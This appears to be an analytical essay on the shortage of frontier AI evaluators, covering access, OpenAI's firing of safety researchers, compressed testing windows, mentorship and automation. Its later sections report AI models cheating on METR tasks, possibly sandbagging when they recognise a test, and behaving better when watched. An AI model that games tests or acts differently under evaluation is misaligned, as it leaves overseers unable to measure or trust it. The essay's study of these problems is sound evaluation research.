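Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

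The limits on conversation matter at least as much for learning as for the missed findings that worried Von Arx. A training record shows when an engineer changed a reward, but the engineer can also explain what went wrong the day before, which fixes failed, and which warning sign everyone now looks for. Newcomers usually pick this up from colleagues, often without knowing what to ask.

Access that helps evaluators learn the work does not always help hold companies to account. Goodfire debugs training runs mainly for OpenAI's own staff, which thezvi thought looked a lot like contract work. This arrangement is probably the weakest of the four as independent scrutiny, but Goodfire's staff may learn more about training than assessors who only review records.

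### The dismissals at OpenAI

Insiders also need to feel free to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

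OpenAI rejected their account, saying that all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that an internal memo "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. In a public statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, but did not say what the breach was. METR declined to comment.

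The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't publish, but because it hasn't given details, other employees have to guess what they can safely tell an evaluator. CNBC reported that Balesni described former colleagues who feared the company would search their personal phones. If that fear is common, employees will say less to Apollo's team, whatever its contract permits. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which is a sensible remedy that would take little effort.

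### How much people can learn on open models

Outsiders can download an open-weight model without any company's permission, read its full reasoning, train it further, examine its activations and often remove its refusals. UK AISI's Inspect software is also free, and METR runs its own suite on it, so students can practise with the same tools as professionals.

Open models aren't far behind, either. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said that its V4 model trailed the leading models by three to six months, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek was judging its own product, but even if the true gap were twice as long, most of what evaluators learn on an open model would carry over to the leading ones. Writing an unambiguous task, building a scoring program, timing human experts and sorting spurious failures from real ones are much the same on an older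 model. METR lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Three of them had no company involvement, and all three were on Chinese models.

This objection defeats the claim that only companies can produce experts. Someone who needs three years to become a good evaluator loses little by working a few months behind the frontier during that time. METR and Apollo have also developed experts outside the companies, although both had special access that a new group would struggle to get. Greenblatt, too, came to METR from a non-profit.

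The gap is larger when open models are compared with what company staff use. If open models trail public ones by about four months, and Anthropic's staff had a finished model at least three months before the public, outsiders using open models are about seven months behind staff. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, seven months brings as much progress as 14 months used to. New behaviours, such as recognising a test or coordinating with hundreds of other agents, may appear in that time, and employees will be the first to study them.

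Outsiders also can't learn some skills from open models. Developers usually publish the finished weights without the full training records, so an outsider can't trace an unwanted behavior back to the reward that caused it. Working with a downloaded model gives no practice in judging whether a company's monitoring works or which of its internal surveys to distrust. Embedded evaluators need these skills, so limited access is a good explanation for the lack of people ready to work inside a developer, but a poor one for the lack of junior evaluators.

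A hiring lead can test whether limited model access holds candidates back by giving the same trial to people from AI companies and people who learned on open models. The trial should include ordinary tasks, such as repairing a scoring program, and a folder of realistic training records with a hidden problem. If the open-model group does well on the scoring program but badly on the records, lack of access is holding them back. If they do badly on both, they need basic training before access would help.

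Developers and evaluators could also use embedded teams to train people. If five developers each hosted two teams of six, and one seat on each team went to a new trainee every four months, 30 people a year would get inside experience. Each team would give up a sixth of its experienced staff. Companies might also object, since OpenAI often approves each member of a research team and may not want to show its secrets to a beginner.

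## Release deadlines, workload and burnout

Evaluators need time to benefit from better access to models. In a pre-deployment test, the developer decides when the model arrives and when the results are due. Short deadlines could wear evaluators out or leave them no time to train anyone else. There is good evidence that the deadlines are short, but much weaker evidence that they drive evaluators away.

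### How a release sets the timetable

Developers usually plan around a release date. Outside evaluators get access late, because the model has to be nearly finished first, and the developer wants their findings before launch. If training overruns and the release date stays the same, the evaluators have less time to work. They can ask for more, but the arrangement is voluntary and the developer can refuse access altogether.

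METR published a log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model.

| November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4th | METR gets an early checkpoint |
| 5th | METR gets access to the model's visible reasoning and sends OpenAI questions about the model |
| 7th | METR gets a second checkpoint |
| 10th | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11th | METR learns that the second checkpoint is the final one |
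| 12th | METR learns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests |
| 14th | METR sends OpenAI a draft report |
| 19th | METR publishes the report |

METR sent its draft ten days after it first saw any version of the model and two days after learning that it should ideally start again. METR chose when to send its questions and draft, but OpenAI controlled the model and the launch.

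METR could not run alternative scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and it examined the model's reasoning in only 81 transcripts, though it hoped to do this for all its main runs in future. These gaps probably didn't change the conclusion, because the model looked like a small step beyond GPT-5 and other benchmark scores were consistent with that.

Ten days can be enough to confirm that a model performs as expected, but evaluators need longer when it doesn't. METR said it ran its April 2025 tests of o3 and o4-mini in a relatively short time with simple scaffolds, and that more effort would probably have raised the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's*.

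### From months to days

The best-known complaint about testing time also dates from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, as Chivers summarised in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and the cuts affected both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, which one current tester called "reckless".

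OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. The Decoder reported that Johannes Heidecke, who leads the company's safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee had also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the model it released, and the company answered that the two were nearly identical. That may often be true, but the bug in November shows that even a checkpoint the developer calls final can have a fault serious enough to justify rerunning the tests.

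In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. In its announcement of GPT-5.6, OpenAI described its "most extensive evaluation period yet", which combined human testers with large-scale automated testing. OpenAI was not replying to the testers, and both accounts could be true, because a company can spend longer on its own tests while still giving outsiders only the last few days.

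*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the most detailed record of how long outside testers have had to test models. It quotes the system cards that developers publish with their models.

| Model | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One week, including at least 2–3 days of attempts to break the safeguards |
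| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days |

UK AISI had Opus 4.5 for eight days, starting on a Thursday, and six of them were working days. Its time therefore halved between the two models, while CAISI's stayed the same. The two releases show how little time even a government with a good relationship with a developer might get, but they both come from one developer and don't establish a trend.

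Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later, ahead of the launch on 5 February. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. An evaluator can always decline like this, but then the model is released anyway and the public gets no assessment.

In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly gave UK AISI no time with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (ITPro) says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) says the decision caused concern in the British government. A government spokesperson said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the week before.

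In three working days, UK AISI can complete at most its lightest tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's account of its first year, describes three tiers. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Tests that need manual work take one to two weeks. The most thorough tier, with experts probing the model and sometimes experiments on human volunteers, can take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier is meant to trigger tests in the next, but three days leave no time for them.

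The institute responded by doing more of the work beforehand. It designed its experiments and drafted the reports before starting to set up the new model. It also considered running most of its tests on an earlier "proxy" model that was similar enough to the final one. Preparation makes the last week easier, but evaluators can't plan their response to behaviour they don't expect.

### Reading a thousand transcripts

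Running each of the 228 tasks in METR's suite five times produces 1,140 transcripts. At ten minutes each, reading them takes 190 hours, which is a full week's work for nearly five people or three working days for eight.

Evaluators let software do most of this reading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had a language model screen 385 runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and people who checked those by hand confirmed 14. At ten minutes per transcript, reading 27 takes four and a half hours, compared with 64 hours for all 385. The same screening program had caught 95% of the cheating in a set of known examples, so METR probably missed little by not reading every transcript.

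But deciding what counts as cheating can greatly change the result. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. Ten minutes is also optimistic for a difficult case, since METR had allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each attempt.

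Staffing needs depend more on when the work arrives than on how much there is. The median gap between changes at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index is roughly seven weeks. Spread over seven weeks, 190 hours of reading is 27 hours a week, which one person could manage. If it all has to be done in the week before a launch, it takes five people, or ten if two developers launch in the same week. An employer has to hire for the busiest week or accept that some tests won't get done.

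Evaluators also test models that never reach the top of an index. Between 19 December 2025 and 8 May 2026, METR added eight models to its public time-horizon chart, an average of one every two and a half weeks. It warned that it might skip releases because of limited capacity, and in May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not covered. A team that measured the eight models one at a time, at two weeks each, would have spent 16 of the 20 weeks on them.

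That would leave four weeks to build harder tests or teach newcomers. Deadlines can therefore keep evaluators scarce even if nobody is exhausted or quits, because the people who could train the next group are always busy with the next model. A hiring lead can check this by comparing the hours senior staff spent with trainees in the month before a launch and the month after. If the hours don't recover, releases are coming too fast for the team to grow.

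METR seems to have moved away from this kind of work. It lists nine full evaluation reports from 2025, six of them within eleven weeks, but only two from the first nine months of 2026. Over the same year it did two larger risk assessments, each covering a period of months instead of one model's launch.

### Is it burnout?

In occupational research, "burnout" has a narrower meaning than tiredness from work. The World Health Organization describes it as a result of chronic work stress that has not been successfully managed. Its three signs are exhaustion, growing detachment from the job or cynicism about it, and a sense of achieving less. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires, such as the Maslach Burnout Inventory. A launch every few weeks with no time to recover could cause burnout, but a single dreadful week before a launch doesn't count as burnout.

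An influential theory by the sociologist Robert Karasek predicts the most strain in jobs that combine heavy demands with little control. Evaluation work fits this description only partly. Evaluators have almost no say over deadlines, and a late bug can undo a week's work. But they have a good deal of freedom in designing tests, and they can sometimes turn one down, as Apollo did.

The complaints about testing windows concern lost time and weaker findings, not exhaustion, so burnout among evaluators is an inference from their working conditions. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) comes closest to describing the strain. It reports an impression that safety teams inside the developers are "already very rushed and resource-constrained". Apollo has an interest in this claim because it uses it to argue for outside assessors.

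Josh Engels and Joe Benton left developers' safety teams for METR in 2026, which suggests that METR's workload doesn't deter everyone. But their accounts of leaving those teams aren't evidence of how long METR's own staff stay.

Other occupations are only a rough guide to evaluators' workload and burnout. Accountants also have busy seasons before a deadline, but they know the date a year ahead and their clients' books don't change overnight. Game developers may be a closer comparison, since they often work long hours before a launch date that someone else set. But a typical worker in either job doesn't fear that a missed error could contribute to a catastrophe. That fear might exhaust some evaluators and motivate others.

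Some evaluators also face harm from the material itself. UK AISI tests whether models would help with criminal activity, and people who probe for violent or abusive content may have to read a lot of it. The closest comparison is with content moderators for social media companies. This harm can occur without deadline pressure and needs different remedies, such as rotating staff, limiting exposure and providing counselling. A longer testing window would relieve deadline strain but might mean more hours with disturbing material. Someone who times software tasks for METR faces deadlines but rarely sees such content.

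An employer could check whether release deadlines drive evaluators to leave by using records it probably already has, especially of how long they stay, why they leave, and how many hours they work in the weeks around each release. Someone other than their manager should ask why they left, ideally a few months afterwards. The employer could then compare people who test new models with colleagues on similar pay who build tasks without a launch date. Deadlines are the likely cause if the first group leaves much sooner, but pay is a better explanation if both groups leave for AI companies at the same rate.

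The results could greatly affect hiring. A team of 20 has to replace ten people a year if members stay two years on average, but only five if they stay four.

A survey inside one organisation would be hard to keep anonymous, because members of a team of six can easily guess who wrote what. METR, Apollo and UK AISI could pool their answers through an outside researcher. Outsiders can't reconstruct UK AISI's workload. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a member of parliament asked in January 2026 which developers had given the institute early access, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary on models under test.

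### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wants outsiders to test models during training. In a post that Axios quoted, he wrote that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo makes the same argument for embedded evaluators.

In a related argument, Beth Barnes of METR told 80,000 Hours that developers should test their best existing models before starting a large training run, then test the new model partway through. By the end of the run, the company has spent an enormous amount of money on a model that its staff are eager to use and that someone could steal. A public release is easier to reverse, unless the developer publishes the weights. Barnes suggested that delaying a release for tests could even be harmful, because outside experts would take longer to learn what the company has built.

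Both made their proposals for safety reasons, but the changes would also affect evaluators' working lives. Apollo points out that a pre-deployment test delays the release for as long as it lasts, which gives the developer a reason to keep it short. An assessment of training can run while the model trains, and Apollo suggests that early ones needn't be tied to a release, which would remove evaluators' worst deadline.

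Testing models during training would also add a lot of work. If evaluators ran METR's suite on ten checkpoints over six months and read every transcript, they would need 1,900 hours, ten times as many as for one release. Spread over 26 weeks, that is 73 hours a week, or nearly two people's work. The peak would fall from five people to two, but those two would be busy for the whole six months. Apollo also wants assessors to inspect training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs, which takes skills that few outsiders have yet. In the simplest version, the developer runs the evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints and sends back the results. This saves the evaluator some of the engineering, but the evaluator still has to do all the interpretation.

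Earlier testing would ease the deadlines only if it replaced some of the work done just before launch. If developers and governments still want a full report on the final model, the same small teams will work continuously and still face a rush at the end. Evaluators could instead agree in advance to check only what has changed since the last checkpoint they tested, unless they find something alarming.

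A developer could ease deadline pressure by promising outside evaluators 15 working days for testing, starting when they receive the final checkpoint and restarting if a bug forces them to rerun their tests. This would delay some releases, so competitors would probably have to make the same promise. If evaluators kept leaving at the same rate after a year of such releases, deadlines were probably not why they left.

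## Too few experienced people in a young field

Hardly anyone is senior in frontier AI evaluation because the work is only about four years old, so longer testing windows would give few senior people time to teach. METR started in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team inside a research non-profit called the Alignment Research Center, and counts 2023 as its first full year. OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4, and METR's account of its tests on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude is dated 17 March 2023.

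The team's set-up that year was simple by today's standards. A program gave the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of actions it could take. The model chose one action at a time while a person watched and could step in. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, and about two months later it announced its new name, METR (*ARC Evals is now METR*). The British and American governments opened their testing institutes around the same time.

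As of late November 2026, no candidate can meet a requirement for five years' experience testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. Someone who joined ARC Evals at the start could have nearly five years' experience at most, and someone who joined UK AISI when it opened could have three. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, so at most 20 of its current staff can have worked there continuously for more than two years and eight months.

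That limit applies only to this narrow kind of testing. Researchers have measured machine-learning systems for decades, and auditors were checking facial recognition for bias well before ChatGPT. Experience looks less scarce if more of that older work counts.

### What has become standard since 2024

Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) compares evaluation to aviation. In a young field, people try out different procedures, as the first pilots did. As the field matures, they informally agree on good practice, and eventually develop formal standards and statistical estimates reliable enough to base laws on. Apollo put tests for dangerous capabilities in the first stage and called them "much more an art than a science".

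Its main evidence was that small changes to a prompt could shift scores substantially. One group had found that slight formatting changes moved some open models' scores by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had seen shifts of about five points from changes as trivial as labelling the answers (1) instead of (A). Google's Gemini Ultra set a record on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, with a new prompting technique, and days later Microsoft narrowly beat it with a different one.

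People can learn a science partly from textbooks, but they mostly learn an art by working beside someone who is good at it. If evaluation is still an art, the number of good practitioners limits how many new evaluators they can train.

Some of it has since become standard. In 2024 METR published its elicitation guidelines, an example protocol, and a common format for tasks that lets one organisation run another's. METR has also adopted the British institute's Inspect software. For its GPT-5 evaluation in 2025, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. In early 2026 METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum.

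Most of this is infrastructure and paperwork, but Apollo also wanted a mature field to be able to establish exactly what a test measures, how much of a system's possible behaviour it covers, and how well results on current models predict results on the next ones. Evaluators still disagree about all three. A year later, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) criticized people for still rushing out fixed benchmarks that they expected to be obsolete within months. Newcomers can now learn the tools from documentation, but they still need someone to teach them judgment.

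### The shortage of supervisors

MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The interviewees described plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, even when an organisation has money for more posts.

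Employers respond by becoming extremely selective. They have no time to train anyone, so they look for people who can choose their own research questions and work almost unsupervised from the start. A bad hire would take up supervision they are already short of, so they rely heavily on references from people they trust. One interviewee dismissed ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Having worked with a candidate counts for more than degrees, interviews or even publications.

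Interviewees said the hardest skill to find was "research taste", which means picking promising questions, keeping a project to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance. In evaluation work, the equivalent is knowing which tests are worth building. Junior researchers can't easily learn this without seeing a senior person reject several plausible ideas and explain why.

The study is limited because MATS chose the organisations itself, describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, and asked about AI safety in general rather than evaluation. MATS also raises money for training programmes, so it benefits if donors believe that a lack of training is the problem. But it trains junior people, so it has little reason to invent a finding that they are already plentiful.

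METR seems to fit the pattern, since its team studying models' inclinations is waiting for a leader before it hires other researchers. Beth Barnes also still works on measurements herself, as a contributor to Kinniment and colleagues' capability update. That work takes time she could otherwise spend supervising, raising money or recruiting.

MATS also heard that some larger organisations had people with time to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal rules on headcount. AI companies use their own engineers to fill most of the posts that turn safety research into products. They do consider outsiders with particular expertise for research posts, and MATS gives language model evaluation as an example. So a junior who becomes good at evaluation becomes one of the outsiders AI companies are most willing to hire.

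### Are employers overlooking experienced outsiders?

A commenter on the forum where MATS published its study blamed employers for AI safety's hiring problems. The commenter argued that organisations prefer people from their own community and can't say what they need, so they write poor job descriptions and screen candidates badly. The commenter also saw no visible effort to learn how established industries run research teams or solved their own hiring problems. On this view, experienced people exist but employers fail to recognise them.

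The commenter was discussing managers and operations staff, and the criticism is more convincing for them than for evaluators. METR's research adverts name the abilities it wants, and it selects candidates by work tests instead of job titles. But the criticism about ignoring outsiders has some merit. When Apollo called for a science of evaluation, AI Evaluation Digest's *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter from researchers who had worked on evaluation for longer, welcomed the idea but warned about "reinventing the wheel".

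Critics have also found faults in METR's work that an outsider with the right training might have prevented. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the people METR timed on its tasks an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. METR recruits through its staff's professional networks, which is quick but makes that kind of bias likely. A survey statistician or an experimental psychologist would probably have raised the problem before any contractors started.

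How useful experienced outsiders can be depends on how long they take to become productive. Nobody seems to have measured this for evaluators, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence from the wider field. It reports that the working weeks OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through new hires and existing researchers who switched to this work. Growth picked up after the Hugging Face attack. Experienced people can evidently move into the wider field within months when an employer decides it matters. However, OpenAI did not measure how well the newcomers did the work, and the researchers who switched already knew its models.

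### No certificate and no career ladder

Evaluators have no standard degree, no licence and no agreed difference between junior and senior posts. An employer hiring an accountant can rely on a qualification that proves the applicant has passed exams and worked under supervision, but each employer hiring evaluators has to run its own tests. An applicant may do a take-home exercise for METR and then start again at UK AISI. People outside the field can't easily tell what to study or whether they are ready to apply.

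Employers rely on references partly because the field has no certificate. This reliance puts capable people without contacts in the field at a disadvantage, such as a security tester in Warsaw who has never met anyone at METR.

A formal certificate might still be a mistake at this stage. An exam written in early 2024 would probably have concentrated on prompt wording, then the best-known weakness of evaluations, and would have had little on agents that look for the scoring program. An exam in experimental design, statistics and the handling of confidential evidence would stay relevant longer, but it would not test the judgment employers most want.

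MATS reports a more modest suggestion, that mentors fill in a structured assessment of every fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare fellows on the same terms. The idea would work only if mentors were willing to give low marks, and it would still favour people who had got into a fellowship.

### How fast could the number of senior evaluators grow?

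A simple model shows how much supervision could limit growth. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that the field has 50 senior evaluators and that each trains two juniors, who need three years to become senior. No junior drops out, and 10% of the seniors leave each year. After three years there are

50 × 0.9³ + 50 × 2 ≈ 36 + 100 = 136 seniors.

If demand starts at 50 senior people and doubles every year, employers will want 400 after three years. The number of senior people in the field will have nearly tripled to 136, leaving a shortage of 264.

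| Change to the assumptions | Seniors after three years |
|---|---|
| None | 136 |
| No senior leaves | 150 |
| Only half the juniors become senior | 86 |
| Each senior trains four juniors | 236 |
| Training takes 18 months, but only the original seniors teach | 207 |
| Training takes 18 months, and new seniors start teaching at once | 407 |

Of the supply-side factors, training time matters most. If training takes 18 months, the first 100 juniors finish halfway through the period, when 43 of the original seniors remain. Those 143 people can train another 285, and after further departures the total is about 407, just enough to meet demand. But about three-quarters of that gain disappears if the newly trained people don't teach. Keeping every senior adds only 14 people. If training takes three years, each senior would have to train more than seven juniors for the total to reach 400, and MATS's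 interviewees would expect quality to suffer at far fewer juniors per senior.

The assumption about demand matters just as much. If demand grows by 50% a year instead of doubling, employers will want about 170 senior people, and the shortfall drops from 264 to roughly 30. Companies' promises to accept embedded evaluators could push growth towards doubling, but nobody knows yet how many evaluators they will accept.

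The model leaves out experienced recruits from other fields. The field would need 88 of them a year who could do senior work within the three years to close the original gap. That is a lot for organisations the size of METR, but few compared with the number of security testers, statisticians and research engineers in the world. The objection about overlooked outsiders is therefore worth taking seriously even if only a small proportion of them are suitable.

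### Experience that goes out of date

Senior people's knowledge of how to test models also becomes less useful quickly. In January 2026, for example, METR enlarged its task suite, raising the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

METR's method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the hardest tasks at about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of these, so few tasks were left that could show where its ability ended, and METR's range for its time horizon was 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

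The human times behind those estimates are uncertain too. METR (2026) calculated that correcting for this might reduce the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. A 12-hour estimate might therefore fall to about 8 hours, or even below 5.

Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them. At METR's minimum of \$50 an hour, Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost \$8,000. If 61% of attempts succeeded, as on HCAST, METR would need about five attempts, or \$40,000, to time three successful ones for a single task. Lee also doubts that experienced programmers would agree, since many would have to leave their jobs for a month. If the models' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by nearly a fifth while a contractor completes one four-week task.

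Skill with one kind of task also doesn't carry over neatly to another. In another note, METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes on those tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google and argues that it greatly exaggerates what models can do in real research, where the work is messier. An evaluator who has spent three years on tidy, automatically scored software tasks may have little practice with the tasks that critics now consider most important.

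Other methods have also become less reliable. METR used to measure how much AI speeds up developers by letting them use it on some tasks and not on others. METR now considers that design unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time taken on any one task less informative.

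One of METR's newer measures, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and their horizons ranged from zero to \$3,300. To price the human work, METR had to interview two leading contributors to the project and get an estimate from a model, a task closer to economics than to software testing.

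The biggest change is in how models behave under test. In its 2024 essay, Apollo worried that a model might do badly because of an unlucky prompt. By 2025, Barnes was worried that a model might do badly on purpose. She told 80,000 Hours that a model could recognise one of METR's tests, reason that its developer would not want a high score for dangerous abilities, and do a mediocre job. She didn't think this was very likely at the time, but she pointed out that a weak model and a dangerous model pretending to be weak would get the same result.

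In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Gal (2024) compares the problem of evaluating AI to that of testing Volkswagen's cars, which cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test but emitted up to 40 times the American limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Regulators could at least test the same cars on the road, whereas a model's most dangerous behaviour might appear only in circumstances that nobody can safely arrange.

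In early 2026, METR wrote that AI systems can usually detect when they are being tested and behave better when they do. It was considering very realistic simulations, though it wasn't sure they were feasible. It was also considering probes for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity, monitoring of its written reasoning, and ways for companies to track incidents in real use. Hardly anyone has long experience with any of these methods.

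If experience goes out of date this fast, the youth of the field explains less of the shortage than it seems to. Someone who worked in the field in 2023 has only a small head start in catching agents that can tell they are being tested, and a bright newcomer could catch up in a year. Yet employers still want senior people, presumably because they value the skills that last, such as designing a fair comparison, distrusting a pleasing result and knowing when to abandon a test. People learn these skills in many other professions, which is another reason to look outside the field.

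### Can AI build the evaluations?

AI tools already do some of an evaluator's work. Anthropic has released two, Petri and Bloom. In Petri, one model plays the users and tools in many simulated conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts. Bloom takes a description of a behaviour, such as flattery, then writes test scenarios for it, runs them and scores the results. A small team can use such tools to examine far more situations than it could write by hand.

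A team still has to check whether the scoring model agrees with careful human readers, which it can do by having people label a sample of transcripts. It also has to check whether behaviour in an invented conversation predicts behaviour in real use. This is much harder, especially if the model detects that the conversation is invented. METR calls sampling behaviour with tools like Petri the simpler part of the problem and test awareness the more complex part.

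Models are much weaker at designing tests from scratch, and their proposals in METR's November update were useless. In the same update, models also had to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. Both tasks call for judgment that no program can check, and developers find it harder to train models on such work.

According to OpenAI's internal figures, its agents have progressed faster on better-defined work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The typical researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months.

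At those rates, an evaluation team could probably hand over much of its routine work to agents, such as launching runs and repairing environments. It would still need people to find the agents' mistakes.

Juniors learn by doing this routine work. MATS Research heard that experienced engineers get much more from AI tools because they notice when generated code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. Its interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years and demand for research taste and judgment to rise. If so, automation would raise the field's hiring standard while removing the jobs in which people used to learn enough to meet it.

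Whether automation helps or harms the supply of evaluators depends on what employers do with the time it saves. In the model above, if automation led each senior to train one junior instead of two, there would be 86 seniors after three years. If it freed enough of their time to train three, there would be 186. An organisation under pressure from the next release will be tempted to take on fewer juniors, because the resulting shortage of seniors won't be visible for years.

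### Training routes

MATS is the best-known route from general technical skill to AI safety research. The ARENA bootcamp teaches the engineering, including how to build simple evaluations. Anthropic pays its temporary safety fellows well. People can also learn in their own time by working with open models. The people MATS interviewed valued fellowships more for the chance to watch someone work for months than for what the fellowships teach.

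Even so, some said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision, and they wanted longer assessments. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would screen four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. A short trial is a good way to find people who are already capable, but it won't do much for people who need a year of practice. If the field lacks senior people more than applicants, it has to train the people who need that practice.

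MATS's study doesn't give the number of fellows who got jobs or the number who now build evaluations. Funders should ask every programme for the second figure two years after each course ends. Suppose one programme spends \$3 million on 100 people, and five of them are building evaluations two years later. That is \$600,000 per evaluator. Another spends \$4 million on closely supervising 20 people for a year, and ten of them are building evaluations two years later. The second programme spends only \$400,000 per evaluator, even though it trains a fifth as many people and spends more than six times as much on each student.

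Some other ways into the field take less of a senior person's time. In December 2023, METR offered bounties for "diverse hard tasks" for AI agents. Through a bounty, a stranger can show that they can write a good task before anyone interviews them, and a senior evaluator can judge a finished task in hours. METR could also ask its best baseliners to write tasks, since it has already tested them on hard problems in their own fields and they know from experience what a confusing instruction looks like.

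An employer can check whether supervision limits its growth by looking at the good junior candidates it rejected in the past year. If it had the money to hire them but nobody to manage them, it should take one senior evaluator off release work for six months to supervise four juniors. Other evaluators should then compare the juniors' tests with tests by established staff, without knowing who made which. Repeating the trial with four experienced people from security, statistics or psychology would show whether the employer had been searching too narrowly for senior evaluators.
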